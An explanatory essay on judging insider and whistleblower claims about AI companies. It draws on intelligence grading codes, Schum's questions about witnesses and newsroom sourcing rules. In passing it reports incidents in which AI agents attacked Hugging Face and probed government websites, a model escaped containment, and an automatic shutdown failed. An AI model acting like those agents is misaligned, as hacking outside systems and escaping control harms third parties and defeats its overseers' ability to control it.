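# Corroborating and weighing insider claims about AI developers

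## What is an insider claim, and which parts of it can be tested?

An insider claim is a statement about a company's conduct by someone who works or worked there, sat on its board, or had comparable access. Most such claims in the AI industry concern safety, such as whether a developer tested a model as promised, gave its safety researchers the resources it had pledged, or told its board what it was about to release. They reach the public through resignation letters, essays, social media posts, testimony and conversations with reporters, sometimes several at once. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four public resignations by prominent people at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and xAI in one week of February 2026.

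AI developers run many of their own safety tests and largely decide when a model is ready. An employee who says something went wrong may therefore be the only person willing to say so. That employee may also be mistaken, resentful or badly placed to know, and the company has its own interests when it responds.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can see some of what AI developers do. Anyone can note the day a model goes on sale, and anyone who runs a website can study the traffic that reaches it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported one such observation. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

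The decisions behind a model rarely leave traces of that sort. People inside the company know how many days the testers had, how much computing power a safety team received, who approved a launch and over whose objection, and what the directors heard before they voted. The records are on the company's own servers.

Outsiders can compare an insider's claims with two kinds of document that the developer itself writes and publishes. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding whether to release them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese commentary, describes it as something like a risk manual for the model. If the framework requires a certain test before release and the system card doesn't mention one, an outsider can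 spot the gap without an insider's help. But if the system card reports the test, and an employee says the team ran it in two days on an unfinished version of the model, the outsider has to weigh the employee's word against the company's.

How much weight the employee's claim deserves depends first on how the employee knows about it. A firsthand source saw, heard or did the thing reported, while a secondhand source heard about it from someone else. The root source is the person or document that started a chain of repeated accounts. Corroboration is support for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the person who made it. If an engineer tells three colleagues that a manager waived a review, and all three tell a reporter, the reporter has three secondhand sources, one root source and no corroboration. The manager's email waiving the review would be corroboration.

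### Four kinds of claim

"They skipped the safety review" is a claim about a specific event, and an approval form, meeting minutes, a message from that afternoon, or a second person who was in the room could settle it. Claims that something did *not* happen are harder to test, because a missing record proves little unless we know that the record should exist. If a company's safety framework commits it to written approval before every release, for example, the lack of a written approval is evidence that the step was skipped.

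Other claims give a quantity, such as "testing took a week", and the difficulty is usually in how the quantity is defined. The week might start when testers first used any version of the model or when they received the final one, so two honest people could report very different numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work). Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, after the two heads of a safety team had already gone. Anyone can check whether those people left. But an outsider would need a staff list to judge whether "decimated" is fair, because that depends on how many safety researchers the company had to begin with and how many it hired in the meantime.

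No single record could confirm a claim about motive ("they did it to beat a competitor") or judgement ("the culture is broken"). The best evidence of a motive is what the decision-makers wrote to each other at the time, though even that may show several motives. An investigator can test a judgement only by checking the facts behind it, and sometimes the speaker supplies none. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI after almost three and a half years, "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the previous year, and Futurism observed that it was unclear which changes Campbell meant. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in the February 2026 wave, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Both statements may be sincere, but neither gives an investigator a specific fact to check.

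Finally, a forecast can't be tested on the day someone makes it. It can be tested later if the forecaster specified what would happen, how much, and by when, but few do. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, compared the company's path to Facebook's. The comparison implies a forecast, but readers could test it only after deciding which of Facebook's steps OpenAI would have to repeat.

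### Leike's statement, taken apart

Real insider claims mix these kinds, often within a sentence. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had jointly led the "superalignment" team, set up to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He was widely quoted as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). This is a judgement that Leike was well placed to make, but no document could prove or refute it.

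Another part of the same thread is more useful to an investigator. Leike wrote that for some months his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power). Lawfare, a legal and policy analysis site, compared this with OpenAI's public pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. An investigator could check the claim and the pledge against the company's allocation logs, which would show how much computing power the team asked for and how much it got. The investigator would still have to settle what the 20 percent was a share of, and over what period OpenAI meant to deliver it. A shortage lasting a few months would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it might have had years to fulfill it, and OpenAI could also have broken the promise without the team running short.

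Lawfare concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic AI risk seriously, and added that Leike had said as much. Leike's quoted words are weaker. A company that puts safety behind products may still take safety seriously, though not seriously enough for the head of its safety team. This kind of shift, from a complaint about priorities to a verdict on a company's whole attitude, is easy to miss because each step looks like a paraphrase.

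### Robinson's essay, taken apart

David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led transparency work on the safety team. He argued that OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He also argued that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

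The essay's title is a judgement, but the essay also contains many claims that can be checked. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, gives the fullest account of them.

| Robinson's statement | Kind | Root source | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, and no automatic shutdown followed | Event | OpenAI's own incident report | System logs |
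| He oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches | Quantity | Robinson | Published system cards for the launches; colleagues or staff records for his part in them |
| He met no colleague with safety experience in aviation, nuclear power or finance | Quantity (a count of zero) | Robinson | Staff résumés, in part |
| The company does not take the care he believes necessary | Judgement | Robinson | Only the facts beneath it |
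| Failures grow in scale as models become more capable | Forecast | Robinson | A dated list of incidents, with the measure of scale fixed beforehand |

The alarm is the best-supported item, mainly because OpenAI itself had reported the failure Robinson relied on. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) covered the same incident report a week before his essay appeared, and 新智元 adds that people stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm. All these accounts trace back to OpenAI, so having several of them adds no support. The statement is credible because the company had no obvious reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards.

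Robinson is a firsthand source on his colleagues' backgrounds, but only for a narrow claim. 新智元's translation keeps his qualifier, "as far as I know", but 爱范儿's retelling drops it. A reader of the shorter version could easily conclude that OpenAI employed nobody with such experience. Finding one former airline safety officer at OpenAI would disprove that conclusion but not what Robinson wrote, since he may never have met them or known of their past. Similar small changes affect the credentials that make people listen to him. Reuters says Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework, while 新智元 says he led the work on the current version. The headline of Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* calls him an engineer, which is hard to reconcile with a job in transparency and safety reporting. These differences matter for judging what he would have seen firsthand.

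The forecast is the hardest part to pin down. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) presents it as a claim that the stakes of failure are growing, whereas the Chinese accounts refer to the scale of the failures themselves. The two claims differ because a more capable model might do no more damage than the last one, even if it could have done far more. The public record up to the essay shows that failures were recurring and that more were coming to light, but not clearly that each did more harm than the one before. In July 2026 OpenAI halted training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It halted training again in September, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.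 However, the incidents on government websites that OpenAI disclosed in September dated from the summer, and according to Condon they did not appear to expose any non-public information. Some of the increase in reported failures may also reflect closer monitoring. Robinson could well be right, but two pauses in three months are too few to tell.

### Accurate in its facts, disputed in its meaning

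Robinson's essay makes five different statements, and a single verdict on whether it is "true" would miss where Robinson and OpenAI disagree. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also pointed to tighter security in its research and testing systems, more work with outside testers, and better live monitoring. None of this contradicts the failed shutdown, and both sides accept that the safeguards failed and that training stopped. Robinson treats the episode as evidence that the company is moving too fast to be careful, while OpenAI treats the pause as evidence of care. Both could also cite OpenAI's decision the same week to shelve the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's safety tests. OpenAI could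 argue that a company concerned only with speed would presumably have released the model, and Robinson could reply that a company that plans like a nuclear operator might not have come so close to launching it.

More documents would narrow this dispute but not end it, because how much care is enough depends on how bad people think the worst outcome could be, and they can disagree about that even when they agree on what happened. An investigator can still report the facts as established and the judgement as Robinson's, and say which further facts would make the judgement more or less reasonable, such as how often the company delayed launches for safety reasons or how often executives overruled the safety team.

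### The two errors and what they cost

Anyone who weighs an insider claim can err by believing a false one or dismissing a true one. Believing a false claim harms the people it accuses, may send regulators after a problem that does not exist, and makes the next honest warning easier to dismiss. Dismissing a true claim lets the practice continue, and most of the people who bear the risk had no say in it. Other employees also learn that speaking up achieves nothing, when it can already do them serious harm. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called mishandling of sensitive information.

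The standard of proof for acting on a claim depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *F* the harm from acting on it if it is false, and *M* the harm from ignoring it if it is true. Acting is the better bet when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If ignoring a true warning would be nine times as harmful as acting on a false one, a probability just above 10 percent is enough. If the harms are reversed, the probability must exceed 90 percent. Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence, but the formula explains why a single claim can justify one response and not another. Asking a company to produce its test schedule does little harm if the claim is false, so it requires a lower probability than accusing a named executive of lying, which would do a lot.

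Readers can make both errors by judging the speaker instead of the statement. Much of the reaction to Robinson, as 爱范儿 describes it, concerned his money. One user on X wanted everyone who leaves an AI company over conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have cashed out. On Hacker News, one commenter mocked him for having earned enough from AI to speak freely about it, and others suspected marketing for OpenAI's coming share sale. A defender replied that a statement isn't false just because the speaker needed money before daring to make it. The defender is right, at least about the failed shutdown, because OpenAI reported it and Robinson's earnings have no bearing on whether it happened. His interests matter more for the judgement about culture, where readers have to rely on his sense of proportion. Deferring to his rank misleads in the same way, because his long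 service gave him close knowledge of OpenAI's safety reports but no special ability to predict next year's accidents.

Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it foolish to ignore them. The same applies to people who leave those companies, and this is why intelligence analysts grade a source and its report separately.

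## How do intelligence analysts grade a source and a report?

Many intelligence services grade each report with a letter for its source and a number for its content. The system is usually called the Admiralty code, after the British naval intelligence division that developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out the definitions.

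| Letter | Reliability of the source | Grounds for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; some valid information in the past |
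| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a rating |

| Number | Credibility of the report | Grounds for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it, and it fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation, but it fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; it agrees with some other information |
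| 4 | Doubtfully true | No confirmation; it is possible, and there is no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation, and it contradicts other information |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a rating |

A B2 report comes from someone who has mostly been right before. It fits what the analyst already knows, though nobody else has confirmed it. An E1 report comes from someone with a record of false reports, but independent sources have confirmed it. If a known fabricator says that a company released a model on Tuesday, and customers could buy the model that day, the report is graded 1 and the fabricator is still graded E. F6 means that the analyst has no basis for judging either the person or the statement. E5 is the worst grade, though F6 is easily mistaken for it because F and 6 come last on their scales.

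NATO doctrine, as Icard quotes it, tells officers to consider reliability and credibility "independently of each other", because an honest and careful source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar may tell the truth when it is convenient. Separate ratings also stop an analyst from counting a source's reputation twice. Suppose a respected researcher says that a company switched off a safety filter, and there is no other information about the filter. An analyst might rate the researcher A and then rate the report 2 because the researcher is so dependable. A colleague who later reads "A2" will assume that the report also fitted other evidence, when there was none.

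### What US analysts have to disclose

A code such as B2 doesn't show why the analyst chose it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to give their reasons in words. Its Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out the rules for many of the written assessments that agencies circulate.

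An analyst must identify, in a numbered endnote, each source that an assessment cites or that one of its judgements depends on. The endnote should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who reads a newspaper story about a memo should cite the memo if they can get it. The analyst must also describe whatever affects the source's quality. ODNI's examples include the source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deliberate deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and where they corroborate or conflict with each other.

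For a former employee of an AI company, the description might read: "Tested this model until its launch and saw the test schedule. Did not attend the approval meeting. Left after a dispute over pay." This is more useful to a reader than a grade of C. ODNI also requires agencies to keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that could change or disappear, such as a web post or phone call. The same rule would suit anyone who follows AI staff on social media. The public rarely sees sourcing information because agencies remove it from the assessments they publish.

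### Do analysts use the code as intended?

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed 695 pairs of ratings from US Army field exercises. According to Icard's review, 87 percent were on the diagonal from A1 to F6, and B2 alone made up about three quarters of the total. More than half of the 36 possible codes never appeared, including E1 and F1 through F5.

A good code should produce some clustering on the diagonal, because people who have been right before tend to be right again. That doesn't easily explain why three quarters of all reports should deserve the same grade. In a 2019 critique of the code, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel suggested that B2 is a safe grade for an officer to assign because it presents the information as valuable and the source as trustworthy without sounding overconfident. They also objected that the criteria are imprecise. "Usually reliable" could describe a source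 who is right six times in ten or nine times in ten. The number scale is also imprecise at its lower end, where a claim on which there is no other information could be a 4 (doubtfully true) or a 6 (cannot be judged). Most claims about events inside an AI company are of this kind when they first appear.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied how people who receive these codes understand them. The subjects were 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the ratings before. Each captain made 100 choices between two reports, one with the better letter and the other with the better number. For example, a captain had to imagine that the enemy would attack one of two camps, with a report rated A3 naming camp X and a report rated C1 naming camp Y, and say which attack was more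 likely. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time, and 78 percent when they repeated the task two weeks later.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each code was true. Their estimates averaged 75 percent for E1 reports and 38 percent for A5 reports. A drop of one step on the number scale lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of two steps on the letter scale. This is sensible if a 1 really means that independent sources agree, because the source's own record then matters much less.

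Only ten of the 37 treated the two scales as unrelated, which is how they understood the Army's instruction to rate them independently. The other 27 expected a B source to come with a 2, a C source with a 3, and so on. Samet thought this was reasonable because, when an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the best estimate of its accuracy is the reliability of its source. That is a good reason to expect the ratings to be correlated, but it doesn't justify copying one from the other, since an analyst can expect a B source's report to be true and still record that no other evidence supports it.

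The captains largely agreed on how to rank the codes, but they disagreed about how good each one was. Their probabilities for a "fairly reliable" source ranged from 40 to 80 percent, and so did their probabilities for a "possibly true" report. An officer who writes C3 therefore can't know what the reader will take it to mean. The code may work even less well than these results suggest, because Samet excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent. Samet proposed replacing the pair of ratings with a single probability that the report is true, and keeping a separate running record of each source's accuracy.

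### When the letter and the number conflict

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mandel, returned to these questions in *The Effect of Source Reliability and Information Credibility on Judgments*. They ran one experiment with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and another with 175 non-experts in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes with no report attached. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the questions about accuracy, informativeness and use twice so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were.

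When the two ratings conflicted, people's preferences depended on the question. Analysts rated E1 slightly above A5 for accuracy, but showed no clear preference in the milder conflicts (A3 against C1, and C5 against E3). Non-experts showed no clear preference in any of the three pairs. For trustworthiness, analysts preferred the report with the better source in all three pairs, and non-experts did so in two. Although the question was about the trustworthiness of the information, people seem to have judged it largely by the source. Asking whether a former employee's account is "trustworthy" may therefore get a different answer from asking whether the event happened, even when the evidence is the same.

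The captains in 1975 put E1 far ahead of A5, while the gap among modern analysts was small. This may be because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, Samet's captains had a concrete story about an attack, while their own participants had only the codes. The wording may also have mattered. In Samet's version, a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", which implies that more evidence exists. Kelly and colleagues used a newer label, "completely credible", which could be just the rater's opinion.

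The experiments also cast doubt on an earlier finding about consistency. In 2023, Mandel and colleagues reported that 57 analysts repeated their own answers more closely when the letter and number agreed (A1 or E5) than when they clashed (A5 or E1). But their measure of error tended to be smaller for answers near either end of the scale, where answers about A1 and E5 usually fall. Using a new measure, Kelly and colleagues found the least error for codes that conflicted moderately, such as A3 and C1. Among the analysts, error was greatest for codes that agreed completely.

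When the researchers rescored the 2023 data, it also showed the least error for moderate conflicts. But the new measure also has a mild bias, against extreme answers. It is fairer to compare A5 and E1 with C3, where the ratings agree but answers fall in the middle of the scale. C3 did better than both, but only its difference from E1 was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether conflicting ratings make people less consistent. The experiments do show that the analysts and the non-experts behaved much alike, so professional experience did not remove the problem.

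### Sources who speak only once

The code suits a service that hears from the same informants for years, because the letters A to E are based on a source's earlier information and a new source has none. Most AI staff who make a public claim about their employer do so once, when they resign or soon afterwards, so they are graded F. A distinguished career doesn't change this, because the letter depends on how accurate the person's earlier reports were.

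When a source is graded F, only the number can separate one report from another, and a claim about a private meeting often gets a 6. An engineer who attended the meeting and a stranger who invented the claim would then both get F6, although anyone who interviewed them would probably notice the difference within minutes.

The company may have made hundreds of public statements that an analyst can check, so it can earn a rating from A to E. If the company gets a C and the engineer an F, the difference reflects only that the company has spoken more often, not that it is more reliable. Icard cites data in which people gave F and 6 probabilities between those they gave the favourable and unfavourable ratings, as though "cannot be judged" meant "about average". An unknown source could be excellent or worthless, and treating it as average hides how much a little more checking might reveal.

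A few insiders speak repeatedly, so an analyst can build a track record for them. Samet suggested rating a source separately for each category of information, which would help here. A former researcher whose forecasts have been wrong may still describe meetings accurately, and a company may be reliable about release dates but less so about its reasons for them. But a letter rating based on only two or three checkable statements in a category would mean very little.

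### Schum's questions about a witness

David Schum, an evidence scholar at George Mason University, developed a way to assess a witness without relying on a track record. It starts with competence, which is whether the witness had access to the event and understood it. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, treat competence and credibility as entirely separate, and say that analysts often mistake a source's competence for evidence of credibility. For example, a chief scientist with full access can lie, and an honest office manager may badly misreport a technical conversation.

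Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* lists the three parts of credibility in Schum's scheme: veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. Veracity is whether the witness believes what she says. Objectivity is whether she based that belief on what she observed, or on what she expected or wanted to be true. Observational sensitivity, or accuracy, is how well she could observe the event.

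Schum (1989), in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, described the assessment as a "cascaded inference", a chain in which each conclusion rests on the one before. The investigator reasons from the statement to the witness's belief, from the belief to what she observed, and from the observation to the event. Each step adds doubt. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. This isn't the probability that the claim is true, since a witness who guessed or even lied may be right by luck.

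*Tests of testimonial credibility (Schum)* (1998), a lecture slide, lists things to check at each step, including how long and under what conditions the witness observed the event, the witness's expertise, attention, expectations, memory, stakes and motives, and whether the witness has contradicted herself. Few of these checks require a history of earlier reports. They also overlap with the descriptions ODNI asks for. Access and expertise relate to competence, motivation to veracity, and bias to objectivity.

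### One claim, graded both ways

Suppose Dana, a tester at an AI developer, resigns and writes: "My team got four days with the final model, and leadership approved the launch before our results were in." Dana had spent a year testing whether the company's models could help people make biological weapons, and had never spoken publicly before. Her manager told her about the approval. A month after the launch, the company turned her down for promotion. According to the system card, testing lasted three weeks, but the card doesn't specify which version of the model the testers used. Dana shows a reporter a message she sent a friend on the third day of testing, complaining about the deadline.

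An analyst using the Admiralty code would first split the post into two reports, one about the four days and one about the approval. Dana has no track record, so both reports get the letter F.

The number for the four-day claim depends on how the analyst reads the system card. If "three weeks" refers to the final model, the card contradicts Dana and the report is a 5. If the three weeks include work on earlier versions, nothing on record covers the final one, and the definitions suggest a 4. Dana's message to her friend can't raise the number, because it also comes from Dana. There is no other information about the approval, which again suggests a 4, though a 6 would be defensible. Both reports would probably be graded F4 and so labelled "doubtfully true", mainly because nobody else has spoken about them yet.

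An investigator using Schum's questions would split the post in the same way and begin with competence. Dana ran the tests, so she was in a position to know when her team received the model, and after a year in the job she would be able to tell a final version from an earlier one. She was not in a position to know about the approval except through her manager, so the investigator would have to apply all of Schum's questions to the manager's account as well.

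The lost promotion bears on Dana's veracity because it gives her a motive to harm the company. But she complained about the deadline before the company turned her down, so she is less likely to have invented the complaint out of resentment. The message contains no information about the approval.

The two parts also differ in objectivity. Four days is a count, so it leaves little room for wishful thinking. "Before our results were in" is more open to it, because the leadership may have seen interim results, and someone already angry about the deadline could easily hear "they've signed off" as "they ignored us".

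As for observational accuracy, Dana could see when her own team received the model, but she may not have known whether another team or an outside tester had received it earlier. Her post is careful on this point, but a headline saying that the company tested its final model for only four days would go beyond what she could observe.

| | Four days with the final model | Approval before the results |
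|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | F4 (or F5, depending on the system card) | F4 (or F6) |
| Competence | Strong: she ran the tests | Weak: she heard it from her manager |
| Veracity | A motive to harm the company, but she complained before it arose | The same motive, and no early message |
| Objectivity | A count, with little room for bias | Depends on what she means by "results" |
| Observational accuracy | Good for her own team only | Depends on what the manager saw |
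| What to check next | The record of when her team received the model | The manager's account; the approval record and the results attached to it |

The code gives both halves of Dana's post the same grade. Schum's questions show that the first half is much stronger than the second, and where to look for more evidence on each. But the questions take more work and need a witness who will answer them. A reader with only the post wouldn't know about the manager, the promotion or the message, and would have to leave most of the table blank. The code is quicker when an analyst has hundreds of reports to sort and the sources have long records. Investigators might also disagree about how much the lost promotion matters, and the experiments on letters and numbers can't show whether people would apply Schum's questions more consistently than the code.

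If the company's records later showed that Dana's team received the final model four days before launch, the code for the first half of her claim would become F1, which no officer assigned in the 1968 exercises. Dana would also begin to build a track record, though only for claims about her own team's work.

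## What do newsrooms check before publishing an insider's account?

A reporter could phone Dana, ask exactly what her manager said, and then phone the manager, while a reader of her post could do little more than grade it. Newsrooms have a fairly standard list of checks for sources like her. The reporter confirms who the source is and what access they had, asks how they know each thing they say and what they stand to gain, looks for a second source, and authenticates any documents. An editor learns the source's name. At magazines such as *The New Yorker*, fact-checkers then go through the draft and contact the people in it again.

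### Who the source is, and how they know

Journalists know who their anonymous sources are, and their editors usually do too, according to Willison (2023) in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*. But a reporter who reads a social media post by a self-described OpenAI engineer may not know who wrote it. The Associated Press' rules, in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, bar its staff from quoting a post if they don't know the author's real identity. They can still contact the author privately to find out.

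Proof that someone works at a company doesn't show that they saw what they describe. Under a 2008 version of the Associated Press rules, reporters had to ask sources how they knew their information was accurate, but could accept anyone reliable who was "in a position to have accurate information". In its later statement of news values, the Associated Press (2024) requires a source to be in a position to have "direct knowledge". The stricter wording matters for stories about AI companies, where hundreds of people may follow a launch on internal chat but only a handful take part in the decision. Dana would meet the newer standard for the four days of testing, but not for the approval, which she heard about from her manager.

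Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to weigh a source's track record, position and motive, and to consider whether they might be an imposter. It also tells journalists to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. In Dana's case, that would mean looking for another tester who had the final model for longer than four days, as well as colleagues who shared her complaint.

### What the source stands to gain

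The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises journalists to promise confidentiality more readily to a reluctant person they have approached than to someone who volunteers information. Volunteers may have their own agenda, or may be passing the information on for someone who wants to stay hidden.

The advice is sensible, but its drawback is that both someone who has just resigned over safety and someone paid by a competitor to spread a rumour are likely to make the first call. The association doesn't suggest turning away people who call first. The first call is a reason to check more, but it has little bearing on whether a particular statement is true.

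Readers also need to know about a source's motives. The Associated Press requires a story to explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where relevant, why they disclosed the information. In practice, the explanation is often that the source "was not authorised to speak publicly", which is true of nearly everyone who works at an AI company and doesn't explain why this person spoke.

### When do the rules allow anonymity?

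Most news organisations want at least two sources before they publish, according to News Literacy Matters, a teaching site at the City University of New York. Written rules are less uniform, and *The New York Times* has revised its own several times. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2004 policy on firsthand knowledge and corroboration, and Poynter (2016) reported stricter rules on who must approve anonymity. iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy* covers a reminder from the paper's standards editor, Phil Corbett.

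| | Associated Press | Reuters | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a reporter may use an unnamed source | The information is vital, isn't opinion or speculation, and is available no other way; the source is reliable and placed to have direct knowledge | The information is of market or public interest and nobody will give it on the record | As a last resort, for newsworthy information; ideally from someone with firsthand knowledge |
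| How many sources | More than one as a rule; one in rare cases, if the person is authoritative and the detail leaves no doubt | Two or more are better; one only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation | A corroborating source for damaging facts that are hard to verify |
| Who else learns the name | A news manager, who must also approve the material | A supervisor who asks on legitimate editorial grounds | At least one editor; a department head or deputy approves most uses |
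| What readers should learn | Why the source is anonymous, how the reporter obtained any documents, and the motive where relevant | As much about the source as possible, and what the reporter doesn't know | The reason for anonymity, and enough to judge credibility and motive |

All three allow a story to rest on one anonymous person in some circumstances, but their conditions differ. The Associated Press considers the source's authority and the amount of detail. Reuters considers trust and direct knowledge, and adds a procedure. The *Times* policy of 2004 was based on the claim itself, and required more support for a fact that would hurt someone and be hard to verify. The *Times* approach suits insider claims best, because a remark in a closed meeting needs a second witness far more than a launch date does. Detail is a weaker safeguard than it appears, since an honest person may remember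 little and a practised liar can supply as much as the reporter wants.

When an editor knows the source's name, it is harder for a reporter to invent a source or overstate how good one is, and a second person can ask whether the source could really have known. Corbett made occasional spot checks at the *Times* to see whether editors knew the names, according to iMediaEthics. Sharing the name also means one more person could expose the source, so the Associated Press holds its managers to the same confidentiality as its reporters.

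Strict rules on anonymous sources change what newspapers print. VOA reported that the *Times* had measured a drop of around 30 percent in anonymous sourcing within months of tightening its policy in March 2016. Some of those sources were probably unnecessary or agreed to be named, but others may have had true information that went unpublished, and the figure doesn't show how many.

A company executive might decline to comment on the record and then give the same reporter the company's version anonymously, which is hard for readers to detect. The Associated Press guards against this by forbidding its reporters to write that someone declined to comment if the story already quotes that person anonymously. Reuters forbids quoting someone on the record and then quoting them anonymously saying the opposite. It also forbids writing "sources" when there is only one.

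### Rolling Stone and the friends nobody called

In November 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", a story about a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, based on the account of a student it called Jackie. Within weeks her account was in serious doubt, and the magazine asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong. Steve Coll, Sheila Coronel and Derek Kravitz published the review, *Rolling Stone's investigation*, in April 2015. They found failures of reporting, editing, supervision and fact-checking, and *Rolling Stone* retracted the story.

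The most important failure was that the reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, never spoke to three friends who, in the story, met Jackie on the night of the attack and discouraged her from reporting it. The story quoted them using words that came from Jackie. Readers would have counted four people who could describe that night, but the magazine had interviewed only one of them. The friends contradicted important parts of the story when other journalists reached them.

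A checker in *Rolling Stone*'s fact-checking department spent hours on the phone with Jackie. Those calls could confirm that the draft matched what she had said, but not that her account was true. The checker also knew that nobody had interviewed the friends, and editors ran the story without making this clear to readers.

Erdely also didn't find the man who Jackie said had led the attack, and she asked the fraternity for comment without giving it the details it would have needed to answer. It later said that it had held no social event that weekend. Had the magazine supplied the date and the description of the man before publication, the fraternity could have pointed out the conflicts then. (How to read such answers is a separate subject.)

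The editors and reporter told Columbia that they had wanted to be sensitive to someone they believed was a victim. Coll, Coronel and Kravitz rejected this explanation for the failure, because the magazine could have called the friends without pressuring Jackie. Reporters who cover AI companies face a similar temptation when a frightened employee asks them not to contact colleagues. Sometimes the request is reasonable, since a single call could reveal who has been talking. The reporter then has an account with one root source, and should either find a way to corroborate it without exposing the employee or say plainly in the story that it is uncorroborated.

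### Documents, and a whistleblower who didn't exist

Even when a claim rests on a document rather than someone's memory, the reporter has to establish that the document is genuine and complete, and that its author was right. The Associated Press requires stories that depend on documents to describe, as far as possible, how the reporter obtained them. This helps readers judge whether someone could have altered or selected the papers before the reporter received them.

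A hoax in January 2026 showed how much easier forgery has become. An anonymous Reddit user, posing as an engineer at a food-delivery company, described a system that scored drivers by how desperate they were for work. The post drew tens of thousands of upvotes. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the user and received a photograph of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge and a detailed, supposedly internal technical paper of 18 pages.

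In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* (2026), Newton described how the story was discredited when the badge photograph that was supposed to prove the source's identity turned out to have come from an image generator. Google's Gemini model detected a SynthID watermark in the photograph. SynthID is an invisible, software-detectable signal that Google's tools embed in images they make or edit.

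Newton observed that the 18-page paper would once have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to fake. Length, jargon and plausible charts used to be decent evidence that a source was real, since few hoaxers would spend a week on them. A language model can now produce all three in minutes. Such a paper is therefore weak evidence, because a false source is almost as likely to have one as a real source.

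The watermark test worked because the forger had used one of Google's tools. Images from other generators may carry no such mark, so the lack of a watermark doesn't show that a picture is real. A positive result isn't conclusive either, because a genuine employee might use an AI editor to hide their name on a real badge. It is therefore sensible for a reporter to seek other proof, such as an email from the source's company account, a video call, or confirmation from a former colleague who knows them. These are harder to fake than a photograph, though a source who fears dismissal may have good reason to refuse to use a company account.

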